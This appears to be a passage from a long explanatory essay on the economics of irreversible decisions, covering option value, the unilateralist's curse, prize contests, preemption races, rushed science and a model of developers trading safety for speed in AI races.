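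The example also simplifies the developer's choice to building everything or nothing. When a decision-maker can choose how much to build, the result does not always hold. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it still holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. The result can fail when people strongly dislike uneven consumption over time, which gives them another reason to commit resources early.

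Sunstein adds that people sometimes do better by giving up flexibility. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to choose badly when he heard the Sirens. If a developer doubts that next year's managers will respond to bad news, the right to decide next year is worth less than 20.

### Investment as an option

Economists later applied the same reasoning to business investment. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, compare an opportunity to invest with a financial option, such as the right to buy a share at 50 dollars within the next six months. The holder can wait to see whether the price rises and need not buy if it falls. A firm that builds an irreversible factory gives up a similar right, and it should count the loss of that right against building even though no money changes hands. In the technology example, the developer should build now only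 if doing so is worth at least 30, not merely more than zero.

Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that the environmental and financial traditions measure slightly different things. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait. Waiting is worth 30 with learning, but without it the developer would still build a year later and expect 10, so the quasi-option value is 20. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the difference between the best plan that allows waiting and learning, worth 30, and the best choice between building now and never building, worth 10, so it is also 20.

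The two measures differ when waiting means giving up income. Suppose that building now earns an extra 8 in its first year, whether or not the technology turns out well. Building now is then worth 18, so Dixit and Pindyck's measure falls from 20 to 12, while the quasi-option value stays at 20. If the extra income were 25, building now would be worth 35 and the developer shouldn't wait. Dixit and Pindyck's measure would be zero, but the quasi-option value would still be 20. A claim that waiting has "option value" can therefore be true even when the developer should build immediately.

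There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions like what the forests are worth to people abroad. A survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. The compensation respondents implicitly wanted for committing immediately, instead of learning for a year, came to more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement on average. The survey had only 158 respondents, and it measured what people said they would pay, not what they paid. Neither result gives a figure that can be applied to a powerful new technology.

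### Repeated risks of ruin

Many dangerous activities involve repeated decisions, and the risk accumulates with each one. If each round carries an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 100 rounds is about 63 percent. That figure is the same whether the disaster is a lost wallet or a fatal accident, but only the fatal accident prevents the person from continuing.

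Suppose that each round earns 2 and carries a 1 percent chance of losing 50, and that play continues after a loss. The expected gain is 1.5 per round, or 150 over 100 rounds and 300 over 200. Each further round adds the same expected gain, so a risk-neutral player should keep going.

Suppose instead that the disaster wipes out everything the player has earned and ends the game. After 100 rounds a surviving player has 200, but the chance of surviving is only 37 percent, so the expected holding is about 73. After 200 rounds a survivor has 400, but the chance of surviving is 13 percent and the expected holding is about 54. The expected loss from a 1 percent chance of ruin grows with the player's holding, so a risk-neutral player should stop at about 198, when that loss about equals the 2 that another round would earn.

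Over an indefinite number of rounds, the total risk stays low only if the risk per round keeps falling quickly enough. For example, if the risk per round starts at 1 percent and halves each round, the total chance of ruin stays below 2 percent.

Players can learn from small losses but not from a fatal one. If ruin is the only visible sign of danger, everyone still playing has a perfect safety record, which may be weak evidence about the risk. Suppose experts think an activity is equally likely to have a 1 percent or a 0.1 percent chance of ruin per round. The chance of surviving 50 rounds is about 61 percent at the higher risk and 95 percent at the lower. After 50 rounds without disaster, the experts should still put the probability of the higher risk at about 39 percent. They can learn more from near misses and small tests, provided that these come before the fatal round and resemble it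 closely enough.

### The unilateralist's curse

The developer in the technology example could decide alone whether to wait, but when several people can each take the same irreversible step, any one of them can end the wait for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes harmful acts too likely, even if everyone wants only the common good.

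Suppose five laboratories could each release a modified organism, and release would do more harm than good. Each laboratory independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that release would be beneficial. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one releases the organism is about 41 percent. In general, *N* actors who each independently misjudge with probability *p* have a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* chance of at least one release.

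In this example, the laboratory with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens. This is a problem even though no laboratory is competing with another, stands to gain from going first, or has a general bias in favour of release. Bostrom and colleagues compare it with the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the object is worth.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. If he had imported a few unwelcome statues instead, his neighbours could have removed them. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo the act, though opponents may still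 waste resources reversing one another's decisions.

The 41 percent figure depends on the laboratories making independent errors. If all five relied on the same flawed study, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a release could be as low as 10 percent. If they instead reconsidered each year and made fresh, independent errors, the chance of at least one release within five years would rise to about 93 percent.

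One remedy is for the laboratories to share their evidence, although they may still disagree afterwards, and some information is dangerous to share. Another is for each to demand stronger evidence before acting. In one of the paper's models, a lone actor should proceed whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four, where 1 is the typical error in an estimate. A laboratory can apply such a threshold without talking to the others, but it needs some idea of how many there are.

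Voting works much better than independent action in the example. At least three of the five laboratories would have to make the same mistake for a majority to approve the harmful release, and the chance of that is about 0.9 percent. Requiring unanimous approval would make a harmful release rarer still, but beneficial releases would be blocked more often. If each laboratory had a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial release, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one of them blocked it.

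Bostrom and colleagues admit that history fits poorly with their advice against acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought that nobody should. Many scientific and political advances also began with somebody who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were often too deferential, so a push towards independent action may have helped to correct this. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their work, cites the admission and takes a much more favourable view of acting alone.

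The disagreement depends partly on how much harm a mistaken act could do. A society can benefit from tolerating mavericks if their successes outweigh many limited failures. But its history is poor evidence about acts that could end it, because any society that can still study its history has survived all its mavericks so far.

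## How a prize for finishing first drives effort and risk-taking

A prize for finishing first gives each rival a reason to spend more than it would alone, and sometimes to take a gamble it would otherwise refuse. The five laboratories deciding whether to release an organism, by contrast, had nothing to gain by going first.

### How much rivals spend

The economist Gordon Tullock described a contest that works like a raffle. Each rival buys as many tickets as it likes, and its chance of winning is its share of all the tickets sold. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100. If each spends 10, either could raise its chance from 50 to about 52.4 percent by spending 11, which adds about 2.4 to its expected winnings for 1 more in spending. Spending therefore rises. When each spends 25, spending 1 more would add only about 0.98, so both stop there.

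The same reasoning works for *n* equal rivals and a prize *V*. A rival that spends *x* while the others spend *Y* in total expects a net gain of *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. Each extra unit of spending adds about *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² to its expected winnings, and it stops spending more when this return falls to 1. Since all the rivals are alike, *Y* equals (*n* − 1)*x*. Each therefore spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², and together they spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*.

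When two rivals compete for a prize of 100, each spends 25, for a total of 50. Each expects to win 50, so its expected gain is 25. With ten rivals, each spends only 9, but the total rises to 90, nearly the full value of the prize. Each expects to win 10, so its expected gain is just 1.

This spending is waste if the ten firms are lobbying for a licence that already exists, because the licence is worth 100 whoever gets it. If they are looking for a vaccine, the 90 pays for research that may produce one sooner. Some of that research will still be waste, since ten secretive teams may all run the same failed experiment. In most races to invent something, part of the money speeds up the invention and part only affects who gets the credit.

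### The gap between first and second prize

In 1981 the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen modelled a promotion as a tournament between employees. Each employee's output depends on effort and luck, and the one with the higher output gets the better-paid job. Suppose an extra unit of effort raises an employee's chance of winning by one percentage point. That effort raises the employee's expected pay by 10 if the winner earns 1,000 more than the loser, and by 20 if the winner earns 2,000 more. Paying both employees another 500 would change neither figure, so effort depends on the gap between the prizes, not their level.

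Luck weakens the incentive. If the result depends mostly on luck, the same unit of effort might add only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of winning, and the employer would need a prize gap ten times as large to get the same effort. Motor racing provides some support for the theory. *Prize Structure and Performance* tests it on 1,114 races from 1975 to 2009 in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, and reports that the results fit the theory's predictions about the spread of prizes.

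### Leaders, laggards and close races

In Glenn Loury's 1979 model of a patent race, no firm can pull ahead, because each firm's chance of a breakthrough in the next month depends only on its current spending. Suppose a firm working alone would wait five years on average. Two such firms would wait an average of two and a half years for the first breakthrough, and each would be equally likely to make it. If one firm doubles its breakthrough rate, it wins two times in three and the average wait falls to one year and eight months. When breakthrough rates are proportional to spending, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as in Tullock's raffle, but here more spending also brings the invention forward.

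In the 1980s, Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races with several steps, in which each firm can see the other's progress. In a simple version, each step is a separate Tullock contest, and the first firm to complete all its steps wins a prize of 100.

If each firm needs one more step, the race is level and they are in the two-firm contest above, which is worth 25 to each of them. If instead the leader needs one step and the laggard needs two, the leader has 75 at stake in the next step, because it gets 100 if it wins and a level race worth 25 if it loses. The laggard has only 25 at stake, because it gets a level race if it wins and nothing if it loses. Both spend less than they would in a level race, and the laggard cuts back more.

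| Steps the leader needs | Steps the laggard needs | Leader's spending on the next step | Laggard's spending on the next step | Laggard's chance of winning the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (level) | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.07 | 0.6% |

A firm two steps behind makes almost no effort, and it would probably quit if it had to pay fixed costs such as rent to continue. The leader can then reduce its effort too, so races are most intense when the rivals are close together. This depends on rivals being able to see the gap, because a firm that does not know it is far ahead has no reason to slow down.

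### Why a laggard gambles

A competitor that is behind can also switch to a riskier plan. Suppose B is 10 points behind A with one round left. The ordinary plan earns 5 points for certain, so B would lose if both followed it. B could instead try a gamble that earns 20 points one time in five and nothing otherwise. The gamble earns 4 points on average, less than the ordinary plan, but it raises B's chance of winning from zero to 20 percent if A follows the ordinary plan. If only first place earns a prize, B should gamble. A would prefer that neither of them gamble, since it would then win for certain.

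The economist Christos Genakos, writing for the World Economic Forum (2017), gives the example of a pharmaceutical firm that falls behind in a patent race and starts exploring riskier projects. The firm would have less reason to take those risks if second place paid well and a third firm were close behind, because a failed project could then lose it the second-place reward.

In a large field, even competitors who are tied may gamble. Suppose ten equal competitors can each take a guaranteed score of 0 or toss a coin to score either 10 or minus 10. If nine of them toss, the tenth can win by playing safe only if all nine lose, a 1 in 512 chance. Tossing as well gives a 1 in 10 chance. Against a single rival who tosses, either choice wins half the time. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, reach a similar result for fund managers who compete over several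 periods. When there are several competitors, all of them start by taking as much risk as they can.

People may gamble in tournaments even when it doesn't help them. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, ran laboratory tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive tournament, fewer than 10 percent of subjects took none in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as play went on. Subjects took less risk when they faced fewer opponents and when the experimenters stopped telling them what the winners had chosen. Copying lucky winners may therefore explain part of the gambling.

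### Weightlifters

It is usually hard to tell from results alone whether a competitor took a risk or performed badly. Weightlifting avoids this because athletes announce the weight they intend to lift before each attempt. A heavier weight earns a higher score if the lift succeeds, but the attempt is more likely to fail.

*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studies 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two lifts, and a public board shows the results after every attempt. The average athlete's best and worst ranks during a competition are about six places apart. Genakos and Pagliero could therefore compare the same athlete at different ranks on the same day, instead of comparing strong athletes with weak ones.

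An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kilograms more than the same athlete would have announced in first place, a difference of about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Simpler statistical methods showed the same pattern, but with a smaller difference of 0.7 to 0.9 kilograms.

The details also suggest that athletes were responding to the prizes. Announcements rose most between first and second place, and next most between third and fourth, the cutoff for a medal. Athletes added about 1.2 kilograms when the rival above them was close and the one below was far away, and subtracted about as much when the distances were reversed.

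Risk-taking peaked at sixth place and then declined, and athletes below seventeenth place took no more risk than the leader. Neither finding fits the simple theory, in which only winning matters and the athletes furthest behind should gamble most. Genakos and Pagliero point out that catching the leaders becomes less likely further down the ranking. A few extra kilograms won't bring an athlete in twentieth place within reach of a medal.

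The theory also predicts that people try harder when more is at stake, but a larger prize may lead to worse work despite the extra effort. At any given weight, an athlete in sixth place was at least 10 percent more likely to succeed than the same athlete in first place. Success rates were also lower at the Olympics and world championships than at the less prestigious European championships. Both patterns remained after Genakos and Pagliero allowed for tiredness and for the possibility that some athletes had already secured their position. They think psychological pressure is the most likely explanation, though they could not observe it directly.

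### Racing drivers

*Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) uses crashes to measure risk-taking by NASCAR drivers, whose gambles can also wreck other drivers' cars. Drivers crashed more often when there was more "crowding from below", meaning more lower-ranked competitors close enough to overtake them in the standings. The number of higher-ranked competitors within reach mattered less.

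This pattern differs from the laggard's gamble. Under the simple theory, a driver with several rivals just behind him should drive carefully to protect his place. The pattern may arise because drivers care more about losing a place than about gaining one. Crashes measure risk-taking less precisely than announced weights do, because a careful driver can be caught in a crash that somebody else started.

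Other studies of motor racing also find more accidents when rivals have more at stake. *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style* (Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski, 2012) found more accidents in NASCAR's end-of-season playoff races. According to the organisation scholar Greve, Piezunka and colleagues found that Formula One drivers of similar age collided especially often if they also had similar status, and when they were high in the rankings near the end of the season. This fits the prediction that close races are the most intense, and it suggests that some of the extra intensity causes damage.

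Laggards don't always gamble. *Leading Effect, Risk Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* studied professional teams in a two-stage contest that some entered with an advantage. It found no support for the hypotheses that leaders try harder, that leaders sabotage their rivals, or that laggards take more risks at the end. In the AI race experiment described earlier, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option, but this result came from an exploratory analysis, not a prediction made in advance. Falling behind probably encourages risk when a gamble could plausibly recover the lost ground and the competitor has little else to lose.

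### Rushed science

Scientists compete for priority, the credit for publishing a discovery first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines whether this competition makes scientists publish too early. In its model, a scientist can improve a project by working on it longer, but she can't see whether a rival is about to publish the same result.

Suppose two scientists are working on the same project, which is worth 100 to whoever publishes first and 40 to the other. If one of them publishes now, she has an even chance of being first, so her expected value is 70. Another month of work would make the project 4 percent more valuable but cut her chance of being first to 45 percent. She would then expect about 69.7, so she publishes now. If she had no rival, she would take the extra month. She would also take it if second place were worth 80, because she would expect about 92.6 from waiting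 and 90 from publishing now.

The model also implies that the most important projects suffer most, because they attract more scientists, which makes it more likely that somebody else is working on the same one.

Hill and Stein tested this on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The archive is unusually suitable because it records objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data, as well as dates that show when two teams were working on the same protein. Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential from facts scientists would have known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures near the top of the range of estimated potential with those near the bottom.

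About 6 percent of the low-potential structures were in a measured race with another team, compared with nearly 10 percent of the high-potential ones. Structures typically took 1.8 years, and teams finished the high-potential ones about two and a half months faster than the low-potential ones. The quality of the high-potential structures was also 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large difference. Because measured races were uncommon even for the most promising structures, many scientists may have hurried to beat rivals who didn't exist.

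Differences in difficulty between proteins seem to explain little of the quality gap, because adjusting for size and complexity reduced it by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to map a wide range of proteins and care less about publishing first. These groups spent slightly longer on high-potential structures, whereas ordinary laboratories spent less time on them. The quality of the groups' work also fell as potential rose, but less steeply than at ordinary laboratories. The difference between the two slopes suggests that competition lowered the quality of high-potential structures by about 0.4 standard deviations, somewhat more than half of the original gap.

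The comparison isn't perfect, because structural-genomics groups choose simpler proteins on average and rarely write papers about them. In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein asked scientists to imagine a project and randomly varied how much competition it faced. Structural biologists who imagined strong competition said they would work faster and run fewer checks, although their scores on an index of quality checks were only 3.4 percent lower. More than 8,000 scientists from structural biology and other fields answered a wider version of the survey, and competition lowered quality scores in ten of the eleven groups.

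Hill and Stein expect this result only in fields where scientists can tell beforehand which questions are important, lose something by finishing second, and produce better work by taking longer. In a field where good results come from a sudden insight, another six months of work might make little difference.

### What finishing second costs

Many scientists worry about being "scooped", meaning that another team publishes the same discovery first. In a 1970s survey that Hill and Stein cite, nearly two-thirds of scientists said they had been scooped at least once, and a third were moderately or very concerned about being scooped on their current work.

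Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the protein archive to measure how much teams lose by being scooped. Scooped teams were 2.6 percent less likely to publish and 20 percent less likely to appear in a leading journal. They received less attention than the winners, but still got a share of it. Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists how much being scooped would hurt them, and the biologists expected a larger loss than the data showed.

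The measured loss may understate what some teams lose by being scooped. A scientist whose rival publishes while she is still growing crystals may drop the project and never deposit a structure, so she wouldn't appear among the scooped teams in the archive. Some scientists may also care about being first for its own sake. Even so, the evidence suggests that scientists hurry partly because they overestimate how much they would lose by finishing second.

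In Tullock's contest, such a belief can make rivals spend more. If the loser also gets a prize, rivals compete only for the difference between the two prizes. Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 80. Two rivals who know this will each spend a quarter of the gap, which is 5. If both think second place is worth only 40, each will spend 15. Together they spend an extra 20, which doesn't change either rival's chance of winning and may be entirely wasted. In the publishing example, the same mistake leads a scientist to skip a month of work she would otherwise have done.

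Rivals can therefore race for a first prize that is much smaller than they think. Better information would reduce this kind of racing without any agreement or penalty, because each rival would want to slow down for its own sake. It would not help if the prize were as large as the rivals believed. States can also misjudge how far ahead their rivals are, which has mattered in past arms races.

### Correcting a rushed result

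Other scientists can replace a poor protein structure with a better one. Hill and Stein found that these later versions eventually recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to competition. Racing therefore seems to do less permanent damage to protein science than the first results suggest.

Repairing rushed work takes a lot of effort because the second team usually has to start over. In one of Hill and Stein's illustrations, a careful scientist would need a year to produce a good structure. If she rushes, she can publish a poorer one after six months, but another scientist must then spend a full year to produce the good one, so together they spend a year and a half on a year's work. By contrast, a rushed survey of birds' eggs that covers only half of the planned species loses little, because someone else can add the missing species without repeating the rest.

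Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between 2.3 and 6.6 billion dollars on such repairs since the archive opened in 1971, based on a cost of about 120,000 dollars per structure. The upper figure counts every repeated structure, including many that brought no improvement, so the lower figure is probably closer to the cost of racing. Neither figure subtracts the benefit of having a rough structure early. For example, the rapid release of the coronavirus spike protein's structure helped researchers developing Covid-19 vaccines.

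Mistakes in a rushed protein structure can therefore be partly reversed, though starting again takes more resources. Mistakes in a clinical trial can be harder to fix. During AstraZeneca's trial of its Covid-19 vaccine, some volunteers accidentally received half a dose instead of a full one, which Hill and Stein think was probably due to the extreme time pressure. Researchers could have corrected the study only by recruiting new volunteers and starting again while people waited for a vaccine.

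## How a rival destroys the value of waiting

If nobody can withdraw a technology once it is built, its developer has a reason to wait for more information before building it. But that information is useful only if the developer can still build when it arrives, and a rival may have built the technology by then.

### Two developers and a year's wait

In the earlier example, a technology was worth either 60 or −40 with equal odds. A developer with no rival expected to gain 10 by building now and 30 by waiting a year to learn which. Suppose there are two developers and only one can build. If both try at once, a coin toss decides which one does. Whoever builds keeps the whole gain or bears the whole loss, and the other gets nothing.

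If both wait, they learn at the same time whether the technology is good. There is a 50% chance that it is, in which case both try to build it and each has an even chance of succeeding, so each expects 0.5 × 0.5 × 60 = 15. If A builds now while B waits, A expects 10 and B gets nothing. If both try to build now, each has an even chance of winning a project with an expected value of 10, so each expects 5.

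| | B waits | B builds now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 15, 15 | 0, 10 |
| **A builds now** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

This is a stag hunt. A should wait if B waits (15 rather than 10) and build if B builds (5 rather than 0). Waiting is the better choice only if A thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to wait. If each builds because it doubts the other will wait, their combined expected value falls from 30 to 10, a loss equal to the value of waiting for a developer with no rival.

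A smaller possible loss makes waiting harder to sustain. If the bad outcome is −20 instead of −40, building now is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 20 = 20.

| | B waits | B builds now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 15, 15 | 0, 20 |
| **A builds now** | 20, 0 | 10, 10 |

Now A does better by building whether or not B builds, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both try to build now and expect 10 each, though they would expect 15 each if both waited. Trust alone can no longer keep them from building.

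For any loss *L*, building now against a rival that waits is worth 30 − *L*/2. This is more than 15 when *L* is below 30, which gives the prisoner's dilemma. Between 30 and 60, the game is a stag hunt. Above 60, building without the answer has a negative expected value, so a developer would rather get nothing than win the coin toss, and both wait. A large enough private loss therefore stops a developer from building without the answer, even when it has a rival. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this restraint fails when a disaster harms every competitor alike.

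### Moving just before the other

The two developers had only two dates to choose from. In 1985 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied preemption between two identical firms that can adopt a new technology at any moment. Their model has no uncertainty. Each firm benefits from waiting because the technology gets cheaper, but the first to adopt earns more than the second.

Suppose a machine will earn 100 for the first firm to install it. It costs 150 today, and the price falls by 10 a year until it reaches 30 in year 12. The second firm gains 20, no matter when the first one installs the machine. If we ignore interest, a firm with no rival would wait until year 12 and gain 70.

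That plan fails when there is a rival. If A intends to install the machine in year 12, B would rather install it in year 11 and gain 60 than come second and gain 20. A would then rather move in year 10 and gain 50. Each firm keeps moving its date to just before the other's until year 7. The machine then costs 80 and going first gains 20, the same as going second, so neither firm wants to go first any earlier.

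Economists call this rent equalisation. The leader wins the race but is no better off than the laggard, and it gives up the extra 50 it would have gained by waiting until year 12. If the second firm got nothing, the two firms would keep undercutting each other until year 5, when the machine costs 100 and the leader only breaks even.

With three or more firms, however, the payoffs need not be equal. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that two firms can both wait and adopt together at a late date if going first gains them little.

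### When uncertainty makes rivals hold back

Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, adapts this model to research with uncertain results and finds that two rivals may wait even longer than a firm with no rival would. Each firm can pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost to start a research project, which then has a constant chance per year of a breakthrough. The first firm to make a breakthrough wins a patent, and the other gets nothing. The patent's value changes at random, so a firm has reason to wait and see whether it will be worth having. The firm that starts first has an advantage, but the other may still make the breakthrough first.

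A firm with no rival should start research when the patent is worth β/(β − 1) times its break-even value, the value that just covers the cost of the research. β is above 1 and falls towards 1 as the patent's value becomes more volatile. With an interest rate of 4 percent, no trend in the patent's value and volatility of 20 percent a year, β is 2, so the firm waits until the patent is worth twice its break-even value.

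Weeds's formulas give the following starting points when each project costs 100 and the interest rate is 4 percent. The last column shows what a single owner of both projects would do.

| Volatility | Breakthrough rate per year | Break-even value | Firm with no rival starts at | Two rivals start at | Single owner starts them at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 200 | 400 | 253, then 492 | 408, then 984 |
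| 20% | 20% | 120 | 240 | 126, then 293 | 240, then 1,760 |
| 50% | 4% | 200 | 984 | 1,477, together | 1,137, then 1,953 |

At 20 percent volatility, rivalry destroys most of the value of waiting, and the loss is greatest when breakthroughs come quickly. In that case, the leader starts when the patent is worth only 5 percent more than its break-even value, whereas a firm with no rival would wait until it was worth twice as much.

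At 50 percent volatility, both rivals wait until the patent is worth one and a half times what a firm with no rival would require. Once A starts, B could lose the patent at any time, so B has less reason to wait. B would have waited until the patent was worth 1,477, but now starts at 977, which shortens A's head start. When the patent's value is very uncertain, that short head start isn't worth the option to wait that A gives up, so neither firm wants to start the race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one breaks away near the end.

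The result depends on how the value of keeping the option compares with the gain from moving first. In Weeds's calculations, firms are more likely to hold back when the patent's value is more volatile, when breakthroughs are slower, and when the interest rate is higher, which makes postponing the cost more attractive. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* reaches a similar conclusion about two firms adding capacity in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, they invest together at the date best for society.

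But holding back isn't the only equilibrium. At 50 percent volatility, one firm could still start when the patent was worth about 470, only because it expected the other to. Both firms would then be about 16 percent worse off than if they had held back. Weeds calls such a rush "somewhat irrational" and expects firms to settle on the outcome they both prefer. That may be too hopeful, because the choice resembles a stag hunt.

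The rivals also wait the wrong length of time. A single owner would start one project at 1,137 and keep the other in reserve, while the two firms wait until 1,477 and then start both at once.

### An experiment on preemption

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2010) tested how people behave when a rival can take the whole prize. In each round, a line on a screen showed the value of an investment. The value started at 50 and moved up or down by 3 percent five times a second, with a slight upward trend. At every step, the opportunity had a small chance of vanishing. Each subject had a private cost, drawn at random between 50 and 80, and a successful investment earned the current value minus that cost.

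The 72 students played ten rounds alone and then 25 in groups of three, in which the first to invest took everything. The experimenters tripled the pay per point in the group rounds so the average reward stayed about the same. They also ran two versions, one of which made waiting more valuable. In theory, a subject playing alone with a cost of 60 should wait until the value reaches 90 in one version and 108 in the other. In a group of three, the same subject should invest at about 67 in both.

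The subjects invested much sooner when they had rivals. Alone, they invested at a median value of about 80 in one version and 87 in the other. In groups, the median was 66 or 67 in both versions, and the difference between the versions was no longer detectable. Once rivals could take the prize, the potential gain from waiting hardly affected when subjects invested.

These group results closely matched the theory but were slightly more spread out. The subject with the lowest cost won about 80 percent of the time, and the one with the highest cost less than 5 percent. When they played alone, most subjects invested well before the theoretically optimal time. People seem impatient even without a rival, so competition made less difference than predicted.

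Two details fit the theory less well. In theory, a subject's profit margin should shrink by about 1 point for every 3 points of extra cost, but most subjects seem to have aimed for much the same margin whatever their cost. This simple rule was nearly as good as the ideal strategy, losing less than a cent per round in simulations. Margins should also have stayed the same with practice, but subjects became quicker to invest as they gained experience, and their margins fell from about 7 or 8 points in the first group rounds to roughly 3 or 4 in the last.

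The experiment is weaker evidence about races in which a hasty decision can do serious harm, because the software did not let anyone invest at a loss. The worst result of moving early was a small profit. Subjects also could not hold back together, as the firms in Weeds's model do, because they couldn't see whether their rivals had invested until the round was over and they met a new group each time.

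### When a rival matters most

A rival reduces the value of waiting most when the first mover takes nearly everything. In the example of two developers facing a possible loss of 40, the one who doesn't build might be able to enter a year later, if the technology turns out well, and take a share *s* of the 60. If B builds now, A then expects 30*s* from waiting and risks nothing, compared with an expected 5 from trying to build at the same time. Waiting is therefore better for A, whatever B does, if *s* is more than one sixth. If the possible loss is only 20, *s* has to be more than one third.

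The rival must also be able to act before the answer arrives. Suppose the first to build again takes everything, and A could build today. B will be ready within the year with probability *p* and will build as soon as it is. If B isn't ready in time, A can act on the answer unopposed. Waiting is then worth 30(1 − *p*) to A. With a possible loss of 40, building today is worth 10, so A should do it only if *p* is more than two-thirds. With a possible loss of 20, the threshold falls to one-third. A developer that builds today because it wrongly believes a rival is close loses the whole value of waiting.

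A fast rival is dangerous mainly when it can move in secret. If B can see A start and can start the same day, moving early gets A only a coin toss, worth 5 with the larger loss and 10 with the smaller. Waiting is worth 15, so neither developer gains by moving first.

Binding the rival can also preserve the value of waiting. With a possible loss of 20, a penalty of 6 for building early would cut the payoff from building against a waiting rival from 20 to 14. That is less than the 15 each firm gets if both wait, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. A joint venture would go further, because the partners would share the full 30 and no rival could build first. When firms would otherwise rush, a joint venture is most useful for delaying investment. Weeds points out that this conflicts with the usual approach of competition authorities, which expect a research joint venture to invest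 in projects that its members would not otherwise undertake.

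## How competitors trade safety for speed

A developer that fears a rival may build too early and may also skip tests to finish sooner. Economists and AI researchers have modelled this trade-off between safety and speed, in which each precaution delays completion.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

Much of this work starts from a model of AI development in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). The model also fits other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever finishes first.

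The model has *n* teams. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if anybody causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

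Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The teams are then all alike, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting an equally careful rival win, is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. The cut therefore gains the team ε*se*/μ. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of a disaster, so the cut costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

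*s* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because capability then decides more of the race and skipping precautions decides less.

With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ of 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 percent. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by about 0.0067. Multiplying that by the 0.75 chance of avoiding disaster gives a gain of 0.005. The cut would also make disaster 0.01 more likely whenever that team wins, which is half the time, for a loss of 0.005. The gain and loss are equal, so the team has no reason to cut further.

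### Why knowing more raises the risk

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A team with capability *x* then chooses a safety level *s* of *x*/2. If its rival follows the same rule, the rival's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.75, so the team's chance of winning is proportional to its own score, *x* − *s*. Its chance of winning safely is proportional to *s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest when *s* is half of *x*. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

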